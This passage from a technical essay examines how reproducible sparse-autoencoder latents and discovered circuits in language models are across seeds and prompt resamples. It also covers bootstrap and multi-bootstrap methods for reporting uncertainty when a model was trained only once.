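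The test is somewhat easier than the task a single-run group faces because it leaves out latents that matched in only one of the other SAEs. The published shares imply that these make up roughly one live latent in eight, and a group without the other SAEs can't identify them. The labels are also noisy. With two comparison runs, a latent that reappears half the time has a 25 percent chance of being called stable and a 25 percent chance of being called unstable. Four comparison runs cut each chance to 6 percent. When Lim and colleagues repeated the test with five seeds, the AUROC of crowding alone rose from 0.812 to 0.857, so noisy labels had probably made crowding look less predictive than it is.

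### Why crowded latents come back

Latents with close neighbours reappeared more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because an isolated direction seemed bound to appear in every run, while directions in a crowded region seemed free to rotate.

A latent in a crowded region might find a match more easily just because of the crowding. To check this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other SAE's whole dictionary, which preserves every angle within that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the first. No latent then had a match above 0.7, so they labelled the latents with the highest cosines to the rotated dictionary as stable, keeping the stable fraction the same as before. Crowding predicted these labels with an AUROC of about 0.501, no better than chance.

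However, the rotation also moves the dense regions. In the real comparison, both dictionaries may be dense in the same places, so a latent could match a nearby direction with a different function. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched latents fire together. The median correlation between the activations of a stable latent and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest among the most crowded latents, where wrong matches should have been most likely. This is good evidence that the matches are real, but it doesn't show that the two latents have the same effect on the model.

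Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts for which every run learns latents. This is plausible but untested. The result also conflicts less with the idea of a reproducible subspace than it first appears to. In the invented plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each latent is as far from its neighbours as the plane allows, but the seed determines the angle of the whole set. Latents can be both isolated and unstable because they have spread out over a region where nothing fixes their directions.

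### Other models and other checkpoints

Fitting the classifier takes labels from several seeds, so the classifier saves compute only if a group can reuse one fitted elsewhere. Lim and colleagues tried this in four settings. The z-scores can use the averages and standard deviations from the SAE used to fit the classifier (the source) or from the new SAE (the target), which can be computed without labels.

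| Source and target | AUROC, source's scale | AUROC, target's scale | AUROC if fitted on the target's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, 1 billion tokens | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-70M to Pythia-410M, 500 million tokens | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| Pythia-70M to GPT-2 small, 500 million tokens | 0.414 | 0.772 | 0.823 |
| Pythia-70M, 50 million to 1 billion tokens | 0.697 | 0.630 | 0.869 |

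The predictor transfers within the Pythia family with almost no loss. On GPT-2, it reverses the ranking if the terms keep the source model's scale. Reconstruction contribution has 142 times as much spread in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M, so it dominates the other five terms. Restandardising the terms for GPT-2 corrects most of the problem.

The last row shows a different failure. At 50 million tokens, the statistics predict stability well within the same checkpoint (0.937), but the fitted coefficients work poorly on the finished SAE, and restandardising makes them worse. A group without labels couldn't tell which scale was right for its own case. The failure also rules out saving compute by training several short runs, using them to label latents, and applying the resulting classifier to one long run.

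The results also depend on the number of active latents. With 256 active per token, only 21 percent of latents fired often enough to be included, 3.4 percent of the dictionary was stable, and the AUROC fell to 0.708 even with labels from the same setting. Lim and colleagues tested only one SAE design and one layer of each model.

Every run for a given model also received the same data in the same order, so the classifier predicts only which latents would reappear if the starting weights changed. Lim and colleagues caution that the shared order probably made their seeds easier to match.

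### A good ranking is not a probability

The chance that a particular latent is stable depends on how common stable latents are, but AUROC doesn't, because it compares one stable latent with one unstable latent. Suppose a test correctly identifies 80 percent of stable latents and 80 percent of unstable ones. These rates are invented, but the two shares of stable latents below come from Lim and colleagues, who found them among labelled latents at 1 billion and at 50 million tokens.

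| Per 1,000 latents | 76% stable | 15% stable |
|---|---|---|
| Stable latents called stable | 608 | 120 |
| Unstable latents called stable | 48 | 170 |
| Share of "stable" verdicts that are correct | 93% | 41% |
| Share of "unstable" verdicts that are correct | 56% | 96% |

Although the test has the same error rates in both dictionaries, its "stable" labels are trustworthy in the mostly stable dictionary and mostly wrong in the other. Its "unstable" labels are less reliable in the mostly stable dictionary, where discarding every latent labeled unstable would remove 152 stable latents along with 192 unstable ones.

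The classifier's score looks like a probability because it lies between 0 and 1, but Lim and colleagues weighted the two classes so that each counted equally in the fit. The score therefore describes an imaginary dictionary in which half of the latents are stable. If it is well calibrated for that case, Bayes' rule converts it:

true odds = s/(1 − s) × (share stable)/(share unstable)

A score s of 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 76/24 gives a probability of 93 percent, and multiplying them by 15/85 gives 41 percent.

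To estimate the probability that a latent is stable, a group needs to know the share of stable latents in its dictionary, which it can't measure from a single run. Using a share measured elsewhere is risky, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that it ranged from 32 to 68 percent across three layers of three language models with three dictionary sizes. A group with one run can use the classifier to decide which latents to examine first, but has little basis for assigning a probability to any of them.

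### Predicting from directions and from descriptions

Gerasimov and colleagues had already predicted instability on GPT-2 from the decoder vector alone. Their logistic regression has one coefficient for each of the 768 coordinates and separates unstable latents from all the rest, including those in between. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of latents called unstable that really are) with recall (the share of unstable latents found):

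F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier identified latents that never reappeared with an F1 of about 0.73, and those that reappeared in at most a tenth of runs with an F1 of about 0.67. Calling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. Fitting the classifier on one seed and testing it on another gave nearly the same results. The classifier must have learned where in activation space unstable latents tend to lie rather than memorising individual latents, because unstable latents have few close copies in other runs.

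That makes it useful only for a new SAE on the same layer of the same model. It can't be applied to a model whose activations have a different width, and even two models of equal width use unrelated coordinates. The six statistics of Lim and colleagues can transfer because they are less specific.

A language model can also predict stability from descriptions of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 the automatic explanations of 100 latents, half stable and half unstable, with anonymous labels, and asked it to classify another 100. It got 88 right, with a 95 percent interval of about 80 to 93 percent. In the GPT-2 dictionary, however, unstable latents make up only about 16 percent of the two groups combined, so if GPT-5 is equally accurate on both, only about 58 percent of the latents it calls unstable would actually be unstable.

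### Checkpoints of the same run

Saving an SAE at several points in training takes almost no extra compute, but the spread between these checkpoints is a poor substitute for the spread between seeds. The checkpoints share their starting weights, and each has trained on all the data the previous one saw. Their scores are therefore correlated, and ten checkpoints provide much less information than ten runs. Any offset caused by the starting weights may be present in every checkpoint.

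In Chanin's three-seed experiment, the standard deviation between seeds was nearly twice that between checkpoints for spurious correlation removal with two latents switched off. For targeted probe perturbation with 500 latents switched off, it was about a tenth of that between checkpoints, partly because that score drifts during training. The ratio differs so much between metrics that no standard factor could correct the checkpoint spread to match the seed spread.

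A latent's persistence during training is similarly ambiguous. A latent that still changes direction late in training is unlikely to be stable across seeds, but one that has stopped changing may have done so only because this run has converged. In the plane example, a run's three latents can keep their angles for the rest of training, although another seed would settle on different ones. Lim and colleagues saved six checkpoints per run but didn't include persistence among their statistics, so their results don't show how much it would improve the prediction.

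### Pilot runs and published seed families

A group that has the compute for only one full run may be able to do many small ones instead. Ten pilot runs on 30 million tokens each process as much text as one run on 300 million, and they are enough to estimate the between-seed standard deviation fairly well. If the metric is normally distributed across seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten runs, compared with 0.5 to 6.3 times with three.

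That precision applies to the pilot recipe, which may differ from the full one in ways that affect reproducibility. Shorter training usually makes latents less reproducible, so a short pilot is likely to underestimate reproducibility. A larger dictionary can raise or lower it. When Gerasimov and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22 to 9 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6 to 47 percent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

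Small details of the code can matter as much. In Jedryszek and Crook's experiments on handwritten digits, only 3.6 percent of latents had a counterpart by decoder cosine under one common setup. Starting the decoder as a copy of the encoder and fixing the length of its columns raised this to 48 percent. A pilot should therefore differ from the full run only in the number of training tokens. Even then, its result is more useful as a warning of a large seed effect than as an exact error bar.

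Published SAEs can replace pilot runs. Jedryszek and Crook released SAEs from their Pythia-70M experiments, which used three seeds, and Chanin released the twelve SAEs from his Gemma-2-2B experiment, along with their checkpoints. Someone who uses a similar recipe can use these SAEs to estimate the between-seed spread of a score, provided they state the assumption that the spread carries over to their own run.

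If the published SAEs come from the same layer of the same model, a group can also match its own latents against them without training anything. A match is strong evidence that a second run would find the latent, because it appeared despite a different recipe and seed. A failure to match is harder to interpret, since either difference could explain it. Chanin used the same three seed numbers for all four variants, so SAEs with the same number may share their starting weights. The twelve SAEs are therefore better treated as three independent starts than as twelve.

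### Several short runs in place of one long one

Instead of adding pilots to a long run, a group could divide its whole budget among several shorter runs, though whether this is wise depends on what it wants to claim. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. Loss recovered differed modestly from the reference at 5 million and was generally very close to it at 25 and 50 million. Accuracy on single-latent probing tasks also changed little.

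Far fewer of the latents themselves had settled. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent matched a latent of the reference under a strict one-to-one rule at 5 million activations, and 29 percent did at 50 million. These short runs may even have had an advantage over runs that simply stop early, because Ghosh and colleagues kept a small random fraction of each batch of activations from the full stream of text, which is more varied than the first 5 million tokens.

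They also prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it and one trained on all of it will converge on the same latents if four conditions hold. Both runs must use the same objective, the samples must represent the same population, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. The plane example violates the last condition, so more data would improve the estimate of the plane but would never determine the angle.

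For a claim about reconstruction, dividing the token budget among several runs is attractive because the scores from shorter runs are already close to their final values, and several runs show how much they vary. For a claim about individual latents, how much stability is lost depends on the size of the budget. In Lim and colleagues' setting, 15 percent of labelled latents are stable after 50 million tokens and 76 percent after 1 billion, so dividing 1 billion tokens into twenty runs would produce much less stable dictionaries than a single run would. But on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found about 10 percent of latents unstable after 1 billion tokens and about 8 percent after 10 billion. Dividing 10 billion tokens into ten runs would lose little stability in that setting, and it would identify the unstable latents, which a single run can't do.

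A group could also use the pooling method of Gerasimov and colleagues to merge the separate runs into a single, more stable SAE. Four source SAEs were enough for most of the selected latents to have a high chance of reappearing, and the further training took only about 2 million tokens.

### What a second run costs

Groups often say that a second run is too expensive without stating how much compute it would need. Chanin reports that training an SAE with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B took about 3 hours on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, for 300 million tokens and about 12 hours for 1.5 billion.

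Evaluation took much more compute than training. Chanin scored 244 checkpoints in roughly 500 to 650 H100-hours, or between 2 and 2.7 hours each. He trained his four long SAEs from one seed only, calling more seeds "too expensive". Two more seeds for each would have meant eight more runs, or 96 hours of training. Scoring every checkpoint of those runs would have nearly doubled the evaluation time, so his objection is reasonable for the full design. Scoring only the finished SAEs would have brought the total for the extra seeds to about 115 hours, around a fifth of the time already spent on evaluation.

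For a model of this size, retraining a typical SAE on 300 million tokens takes only slightly longer than running the benchmark suite once. A group that has enough compute to evaluate the SAE thoroughly can usually train a second one, perhaps by scoring fewer checkpoints.

Training an SAE takes more compute when the language model is larger, because the model has to process every training token, and for the largest models one run may be the limit. Even then, a group that plans ahead can train two SAEs on the same activations, so that the language model runs only once. The two SAEs will see the data in the same order, so their differences will come only from their starting weights.

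One extra run is enough to estimate the share of latents that reappear, which the single-run classifier lacks. It also labels each latent by whether it reappeared. A group could then use the six statistics to fit a classifier to its own labels, without equal class weights and without dropping any latents. Its scores would estimate each latent's chance of reappearing in another run of the same recipe.

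## Circuits found in one fixed model

A group that can train a model only once can still repeat its analysis of that model. This is easiest when the analysis involves no training, as in the search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components said to produce a given behaviour, such as choosing the right verb form. The fastest search methods score every component with a few passes through the model per prompt, so a researcher can rerun the whole search on resampled prompts and see how often the result changes. This measures how much the circuit depends on the prompts, but not whether a retrained model would contain it.

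### From patching to a circuit

Circuit researchers treat a language model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An edge connects two nodes when one reads the other's output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. A typical search has three steps:

1. Patch. Pair a clean prompt, such as "The book on the table", with a corrupted one, "The books on the table". Run the clean prompt, but replace the signal along one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. The change in the output, here the model's preference for a singular verb, is the edge's causal importance on that prompt.
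2. Average each edge's importance over many prompts.
3. Keep the edges with the largest averages and drop any that connect to nothing.

Patching every edge separately takes many runs, so most studies approximate step 1. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, which is the output's sensitivity to small changes in that activation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) refines EAP with a method called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean prompts.

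Researchers measure how faithful the finished circuit is by holding all edges outside the circuit at their corrupted values and checking how closely the output matches the full model's.

### How a tiny change in scores changes the circuit

Suppose a search keeps the three highest-scoring edges, and a researcher runs it on two samples of prompts. The scores are invented:

| Edge | First sample | Second sample |
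|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.39 | 0.41 |

No score differs by more than 0.02 between the two columns, and their correlation is 0.997. Yet the first circuit is A, B and C, and the second is A, B and E. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Here it is 2/4, or 0.5.

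More prompts help only if the edges differ in importance. If each edge's importance has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, and the errors of different edges are independent, a gap of 0.01 between two edges is twice its standard error at about 3,000 prompts. If C, D and E are equally important, each is selected for the last place in the circuit a third of the time, however many prompts are used.

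An interval for the circuit's faithfulness doesn't reflect any of this. Suppose each of the three possible circuits reproduces 85 percent of the model's behaviour. A bootstrap that keeps the first circuit fixed and resamples the test prompts might give an interval of 83 to 87 percent. That is a valid artifact claim about A, B and C. But the bootstrap starts after the circuit has been selected, so the interval would be the same whether C was selected easily or by luck.

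Scoring the circuit on the same prompts used to select it biases the score upward. If edges C, D and E all have a true importance of 0.40 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the highest estimate will average 0.417. Using separate test prompts removes this bias but doesn't show that another edge could have been selected.

### A hundred resampled datasets

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how unstable real searches are, starting with single edges in GPT-2 small. With exact patching, the standard deviation of an edge's importance across prompts was often about half the mean, as in the example above. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean, which would raise the example's 3,000 prompts to more than 12,000.

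They then drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each task and reran the whole EAP-IG search on each one. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads that Mary and John went somewhere and that John gave something away, and must name Mary as the recipient. Subject–verb agreement requires the verb form that matches the subject, and Greater-Than requires a year later than one in the prompt. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. The standard deviations in brackets are the square roots of the published variances.

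| Task | Model | Jaccard index between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (0.08) | 0.21 (0.02) |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (0.12) | 0.21 (0.02) |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (0.33) | 0.66 (0.05) |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (0.26) | 0.69 (0.05) |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.03) |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 (0.12) | 0.80 (0.03) |
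| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 (0.11) | 0.75 (0.03) |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.08 (0.02) |

The average Jaccard index is 0.56. The perfect score in the last row apparently comes from a circuit with a single edge, and without that row the average is 0.50. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.50 share two thirds of their edges.

The first row shows the problem from the invented example in a real model. Circuit error barely changes between resamples, so a researcher who reported only that error would have a narrow interval. But the circuits found on two different resamples typically share only about 59 percent of their edges.

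Some of the other rows are weaker evidence about the models. The Llama circuits for IOI and agreement disagree with the full model on 66 to 80 percent of prompts, so they explain little of the behaviour. GPT-2 small on IOI is a fairer test, because its circuits are accurate on 89 percent of prompts and still have an average index of only 0.67. A single edge also changes the index more when the circuit is small. One EAP-IG circuit for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B has seven edges, and swapping one of them lowers the index from 1 to 0.75.

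Méloux and colleagues also tried new datasets from the same generators and paraphrased prompts. On the five task-model combinations that all three experiments cover, the average index was 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, compared with 0.43 for the bootstrap. This gap is odd because the average of a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as the average of a new sample of the same size. Circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI also fell from 0.66 to about 0.15, so the experiments probably differed in more than the resampling. The gap is therefore poor evidence that circuits are more stable under rewording than under resampling.

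### Changing the method instead of the prompts

The bootstrap measures sampling variance, which more prompts can reduce. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this variance from sensitivity to the method, which remains no matter how many prompts a researcher uses. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and patch type, and compared each resulting circuit with the most central of the seven.

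On Greater-Than, five of the seven circuits had the same circuit error, 0.20, but their Jaccard index with the central circuit ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. The circuit with the lowest index has 10 edges and the central circuit has 28, and the published figures imply that they share three. Because the two differ in size, their index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the central circuit had contained all 10 edges.

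This index can be very misleading when circuits differ in size. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, one method returned a circuit with 448 edges, while the central circuit had seven. The index was 0.016, or 7/448, which means the larger circuit contains all seven edges of the smaller one. When sizes differ this much, the fraction of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one is more informative.

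The choice of corrupted input also affects which circuit is found. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise of varying strength to the token embeddings. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at a noise strength of about 0.2. A change in the circuit isn't necessarily an error here, because the edges that carry a small disturbance may differ from those that carry a large one.

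### A less noisy way to score edges

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that a better scoring rule can reduce the sampling variance. EAP-IG multiplies an edge's total change in activation by its average gradient. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step and adds the products.

The difference can reverse a ranking. In a case based on their proof, the input moves from corrupted to clean in three steps:

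- One edge's activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect on the output is 2/3.
- Another edge's activation changes by 1 at every step, with a gradient of 1/3 throughout. Its true effect is 1.

EAP-IG gives the first edge a score of 5/3 × 2/3, or 1.11, and the second 3 × 1/3, or 1, so it ranks the less important edge higher. CEAP scores them 0.67 and 1, which is the correct order. Both EAP-IG scores in the published proof are three times too large, but this doesn't affect their order. CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their effects add up, but later layers in a real model can combine those effects in more complicated ways.

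To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and measured the pairwise overlap of the four resulting circuits. They did this for the same three tasks on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, but they were not consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues also searched for circuits separately within each sentence template, which removes one source of variation, so their overlaps aren't directly comparable with those of Méloux and colleagues.

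EAP-IG is no longer the leading method. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that a newer method took first place on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's leaderboard, which ranks circuits by faithfulness. A high rank doesn't show that a method would choose the same edges on new prompts.

### A different circuit for each template

Wu and colleagues give a different explanation for why rewording prompts changes the circuit. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared them. For agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to template, overlapping heavily within each group and barely between them. If they are right, a search over mixed templates averages several circuits, so its result depends on the mixture.

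In one example, the circuits for two agreement prompts with different templates had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164 of them (a Jaccard index of 0.126). On the second prompt, the full model preferred the correct plural verb by 0.120 in probability, and the prompt's own circuit preferred it by 0.072. The first prompt's circuit gave −0.224, a preference for the wrong verb. On the first prompt, the second prompt's circuit mostly worked, giving 0.257 compared with 0.353 for the full model. An intervention on a circuit can therefore backfire on a new phrasing, but low overlap doesn't mean it always will.

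They also tested whether models trained to have mostly zero weights would merge these circuits. On a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, the average index between templates was 0.31 for a sparse model and 0.37 for an ordinary model with similar performance. On a task about "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 for both. Each circuit contained about 5.2 percent of the edges, and two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03. Circuits for different templates therefore share roughly half of their edges, much more than expected by chance, but the sparse model did not merge them into one.

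Wu and colleagues conclude from a few simple tasks that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. This variety of phrasing affects which unit a researcher should resample. Their IOI data use 14 templates filled with different names, places and objects. Resampling prompts is right for a claim about new names in those templates, but a claim about new phrasings has a sample size of 14, however many names the researcher inserts.

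### Extreme scores on single prompts

Even a circuit that is faithful on average can have terrible scores on some prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is largely benign. Let Q be the change in the model's verb preference between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Their measure of unfaithfulness is

U = |1 − Q of the circuit / Q of the full model|

When the full model's Q is close to zero, a small absolute error makes U very large. On one agreement prompt, U was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 edges and rose to around 80 as the circuit grew. Across prompts, U tended to be largest where the full model's Q was small, even though the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller there. This pattern broadly held for three tasks and two models, with some exceptions on Greater-Than.

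They recommend summing Q over all prompts before dividing, the same choice as pooling explained variance over documents. This prevents one tiny denominator from dominating the score, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the full model's Q is 0.01 on one prompt and 0.50 on another, and the circuit's Q is 0.21 and 0.30. The unfaithfulness U is then 20 on the first prompt and 0.4 on the second. Q sums to 0.51 for both the full model and the circuit, so the pooled unfaithfulness is zero even though the circuit is off by 0.20 on each prompt. Reporting the average absolute gap as well would reveal these errors.

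### Different edges, same behaviour

The finding about what a circuit does can be stable even when the list of its edges is not. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model continues a sequence it has already seen. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control, and ran three searches for each combination of model and condition.

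Circuits from different bands had different edges, but so did circuits from repeated searches within one band. Edges specific to one band also improved performance on the others. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges. Their test had an 80 percent chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could have missed very small differences. The same pipeline did detect the difference in small transformers trained to use two different rules.

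The test has to keep only the edges that the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any node that sends a selected edge, and this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Circuits scored this way can look interchangeable because of edges that no search selected.

Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and checks the effect on the output. The full extraction pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten per circuit, so a hundred bootstrap runs would take roughly a thousand GPU-hours per circuit. EAP-IG is faster but was not an adequate substitute here, because at the same circuit sizes it recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy in the larger models, compared with 79 to 99 percent for ACDC.

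### Reporting how often each edge is selected

An interval should cover every step that could have come out differently with other data. For a circuit, this means bootstrapping the whole search:

1. Draw a new dataset with replacement, keeping each clean prompt with its corrupted partner and using templates as the unit if the claim is about new phrasings.
2. Repeat the scoring, averaging and selection, including any tuning of the threshold.
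3. Score the new circuit on separate test prompts.
4. After at least 100 repetitions, report the selection frequency of each edge, which is the share of circuits that contain it, along with the average Jaccard index and the spread of the faithfulness scores.

If the test prompts are also redrawn each time, that spread reflects both the selection and the test sample. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8, which only the one-edge circuit reaches in their bootstrap results.

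Selection frequencies show which parts of a circuit a researcher can rely on. Méloux and colleagues pooled 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, found by varying the data and the method together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30 percent of them. The most frequent edge, from a late MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5 percent. They list four edges with frequencies above 80 percent, although they give the number as seven in the accompanying text. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select.

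A frequency means little without a description of what varied between runs. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps the prompt and the edge scores fixed and varies only the pruning thresholds. Edges that survive every setting form the core, those that survive at least half are "contingent", and the rest count as noise. With nine settings, the average index between the resulting circuits was 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 on Llama-3.2-1B. The extra computation took 0.19 seconds. Because the prompt was fixed, a core edge could still disappear with new prompts. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) instead repeats the search on image models and finds that circuits become steadily more stable as the dataset grows.

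A selection frequency measures how often an edge reappears under resampling, not the probability that the edge is real. *CoLaDAG* (2026), a study of gut bacteria in mice, makes this point about a network of bacterial interactions. Half of the 284 edges in its original network reappeared in no more than about 45 percent of the resampled networks. Resampling whole mice instead of single samples made the edges look less stable, just as resampling documents instead of tokens widens an interval.

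Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use the bootstrap to choose which edges to include in a circuit. They found that the scores of 9.1 percent of edges in GPT-2 on IOI, and 6.5 percent in Qwen-2.5 on a multiple-choice task, changed sign across ten samples. Their filter keeps an edge only if an interval around its score clears a threshold. Together with a new selection algorithm, it improved one measure of faithfulness in four of six test cases. But the interval is too narrow to be a confidence interval, because they divide the standard deviation of the bootstrap scores, which is already the standard error, by the square root of the number of resamples. With ten resamples, a nominal 95 percent interval would contain the true score less than half the time, and more resamples would lower that coverage further.

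Even a correct bootstrap can make an edge selected by chance look reliable. Suppose two edges are equally important, but the circuit has room for only one of them. The original prompts will favour one by chance, and every bootstrap sample inherits that advantage. In about one study in five, one of the two edges will have a selection frequency above 90 percent, although each would be selected half the time on new data. For tasks like IOI, where a program writes the prompts, researchers can avoid this problem by generating a new dataset for each run instead of resampling the old one.

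## When the model under study was itself trained only once

Repeating a circuit search on new prompts shows how consistent the result is for one model, and training more SAEs on that model shows how consistent its dictionary is. Neither step involves training a second language model. Paulo and Belrose, for example, compared nine SAEs, but all nine were trained on activations from the same copy of Pythia-160M, so any peculiarity of that copy affected all of them.

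### Model runs, SAE runs and documents

An SAE score varies at three levels. Let τ_M² be the variance between runs of the language model, τ_S² the variance between SAE runs on the same model, and σ² the variance between documents. If a study trains M models and S SAEs on each, and scores every SAE on the same n documents, the variance of the overall average is roughly

τ_M²/M + τ_S²/(M × S) + σ²/n

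Training more SAEs per model shrinks only the middle variance term. In this invented example, τ_M is 0.02, τ_S is 0.01, σ is 0.1 and n is 10,000, and the three variance terms are given in millionths.

| Design | Model term | SAE term | Document term | 95% half-width for the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one SAE | 400 | 100 | 1 | 0.044 |
| One model, ten SAEs | 400 | 10 | 1 | 0.040 |
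| Five models, two SAEs each | 80 | 10 | 1 | 0.019 |
| Ten models, one SAE each | 40 | 10 | 1 | 0.014 |

The last three designs all use ten SAEs. A researcher with one model and ten SAEs would compute a half-width of about 0.0065 from the SAE and document terms, which is six times too narrow for a claim about retrained models.

### The multi-bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues devised the multi-bootstrap for studies that have several trained models and a limited test set. BERT itself is long out of date, but the method works for any family of retrained models:

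1. From the available training runs, draw the same number with replacement.
2. Draw a full-sized set of test examples with replacement.
3. Average the scores of the drawn runs on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and read the interval off the results.

If each model has several inner runs, such as SAEs, the procedure draws whole models and averages over all of each model's inner runs. The spread between these averages already includes the SAE variation that remains after averaging.

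To compare two methods, the researcher applies both to each model where possible and draws the same models for both. Each model's offset then largely cancels in the difference between the methods. For example, two SAE designs can be paired this way if both are trained on the same five language models. When the methods' results come from separate training runs, the researcher draws runs independently for each method but still uses the same examples for both.

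Sellam and colleagues tested both versions on their gender-bias correlation, which covers 60 occupations. Briefly training each of their 25 models on sentences with swapped pronouns lowered the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261. The paired p-value was 0.001. They then trained 25 new models on such sentences from the start, which lowered the correlation by a further 0.064. For this unpaired comparison, the p-value depended on what they resampled:

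| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the runs would have made the further improvement look well established. But resampling both can overstate the variance, as Schütt and colleagues showed for people and stimuli. If the differences are roughly normal, applying their correction to the standard errors implied by these p-values gives a p-value of about 0.06 instead of 0.132. This figure is rough because a p-value of 0.005 rests on about five of the 1,000 resamples.

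The multi-bootstrap also needs more than a few runs. Three runs give only ten distinct resamples of the runs, and each resample has a one in nine chance of containing the same run three times. A t interval on the three runs' averages is safer.

### When one side has a single run

Researchers often want to compare a new recipe, trained several times, with a published model that was trained only once. Sellam and colleagues recommend computing an interval from the new recipe's runs and reporting where the published model's score falls relative to it. They caution that this doesn't show how much scores would vary if the published model's recipe were run again.

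To judge whether the single model is unusual, the researcher should compare it with the range expected for a new run, rather than with the interval for the average of the existing runs. With 25 runs and plenty of test data, the 95 percent range for a new run extends about 2.1 between-run standard deviations on each side of the average. The interval for the average extends only about 0.4 standard deviations on each side, so about 70 percent of new runs from the same recipe would fall outside it.

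Comparing the models by rank avoids assuming that their scores are normally distributed. If the published model came from the same recipe as the 25 others, it would have a 1 in 26 chance of scoring highest. With only nine other runs, the chance would be 1 in 10, so even a score above all nine would be weak evidence of a difference.

If both sides have one run, the multi-bootstrap becomes an ordinary bootstrap over test examples and supports no claim about the recipes.

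### What retrained language models have in common

PolyPythias (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the main public family of retrained GPT-type models. It adds nine runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches, so differences between runs reflect the combined effect of both.

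Within each size, models trained from different seeds generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but often gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), and found that it settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree by chance on a quarter of four-option questions, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62 percent of them. Simple classifiers trained to read grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' activations performed similarly across seeds.

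Two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers, with spikes in their training loss and sudden drops in performance. A group that trained only one model at this size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier. Van der Wal and colleagues could recognise the outliers from statistics of the weights, even with a method fitted to smaller models, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict performance reliably. The prediction also came from a regression on only ten runs, two of them extreme.

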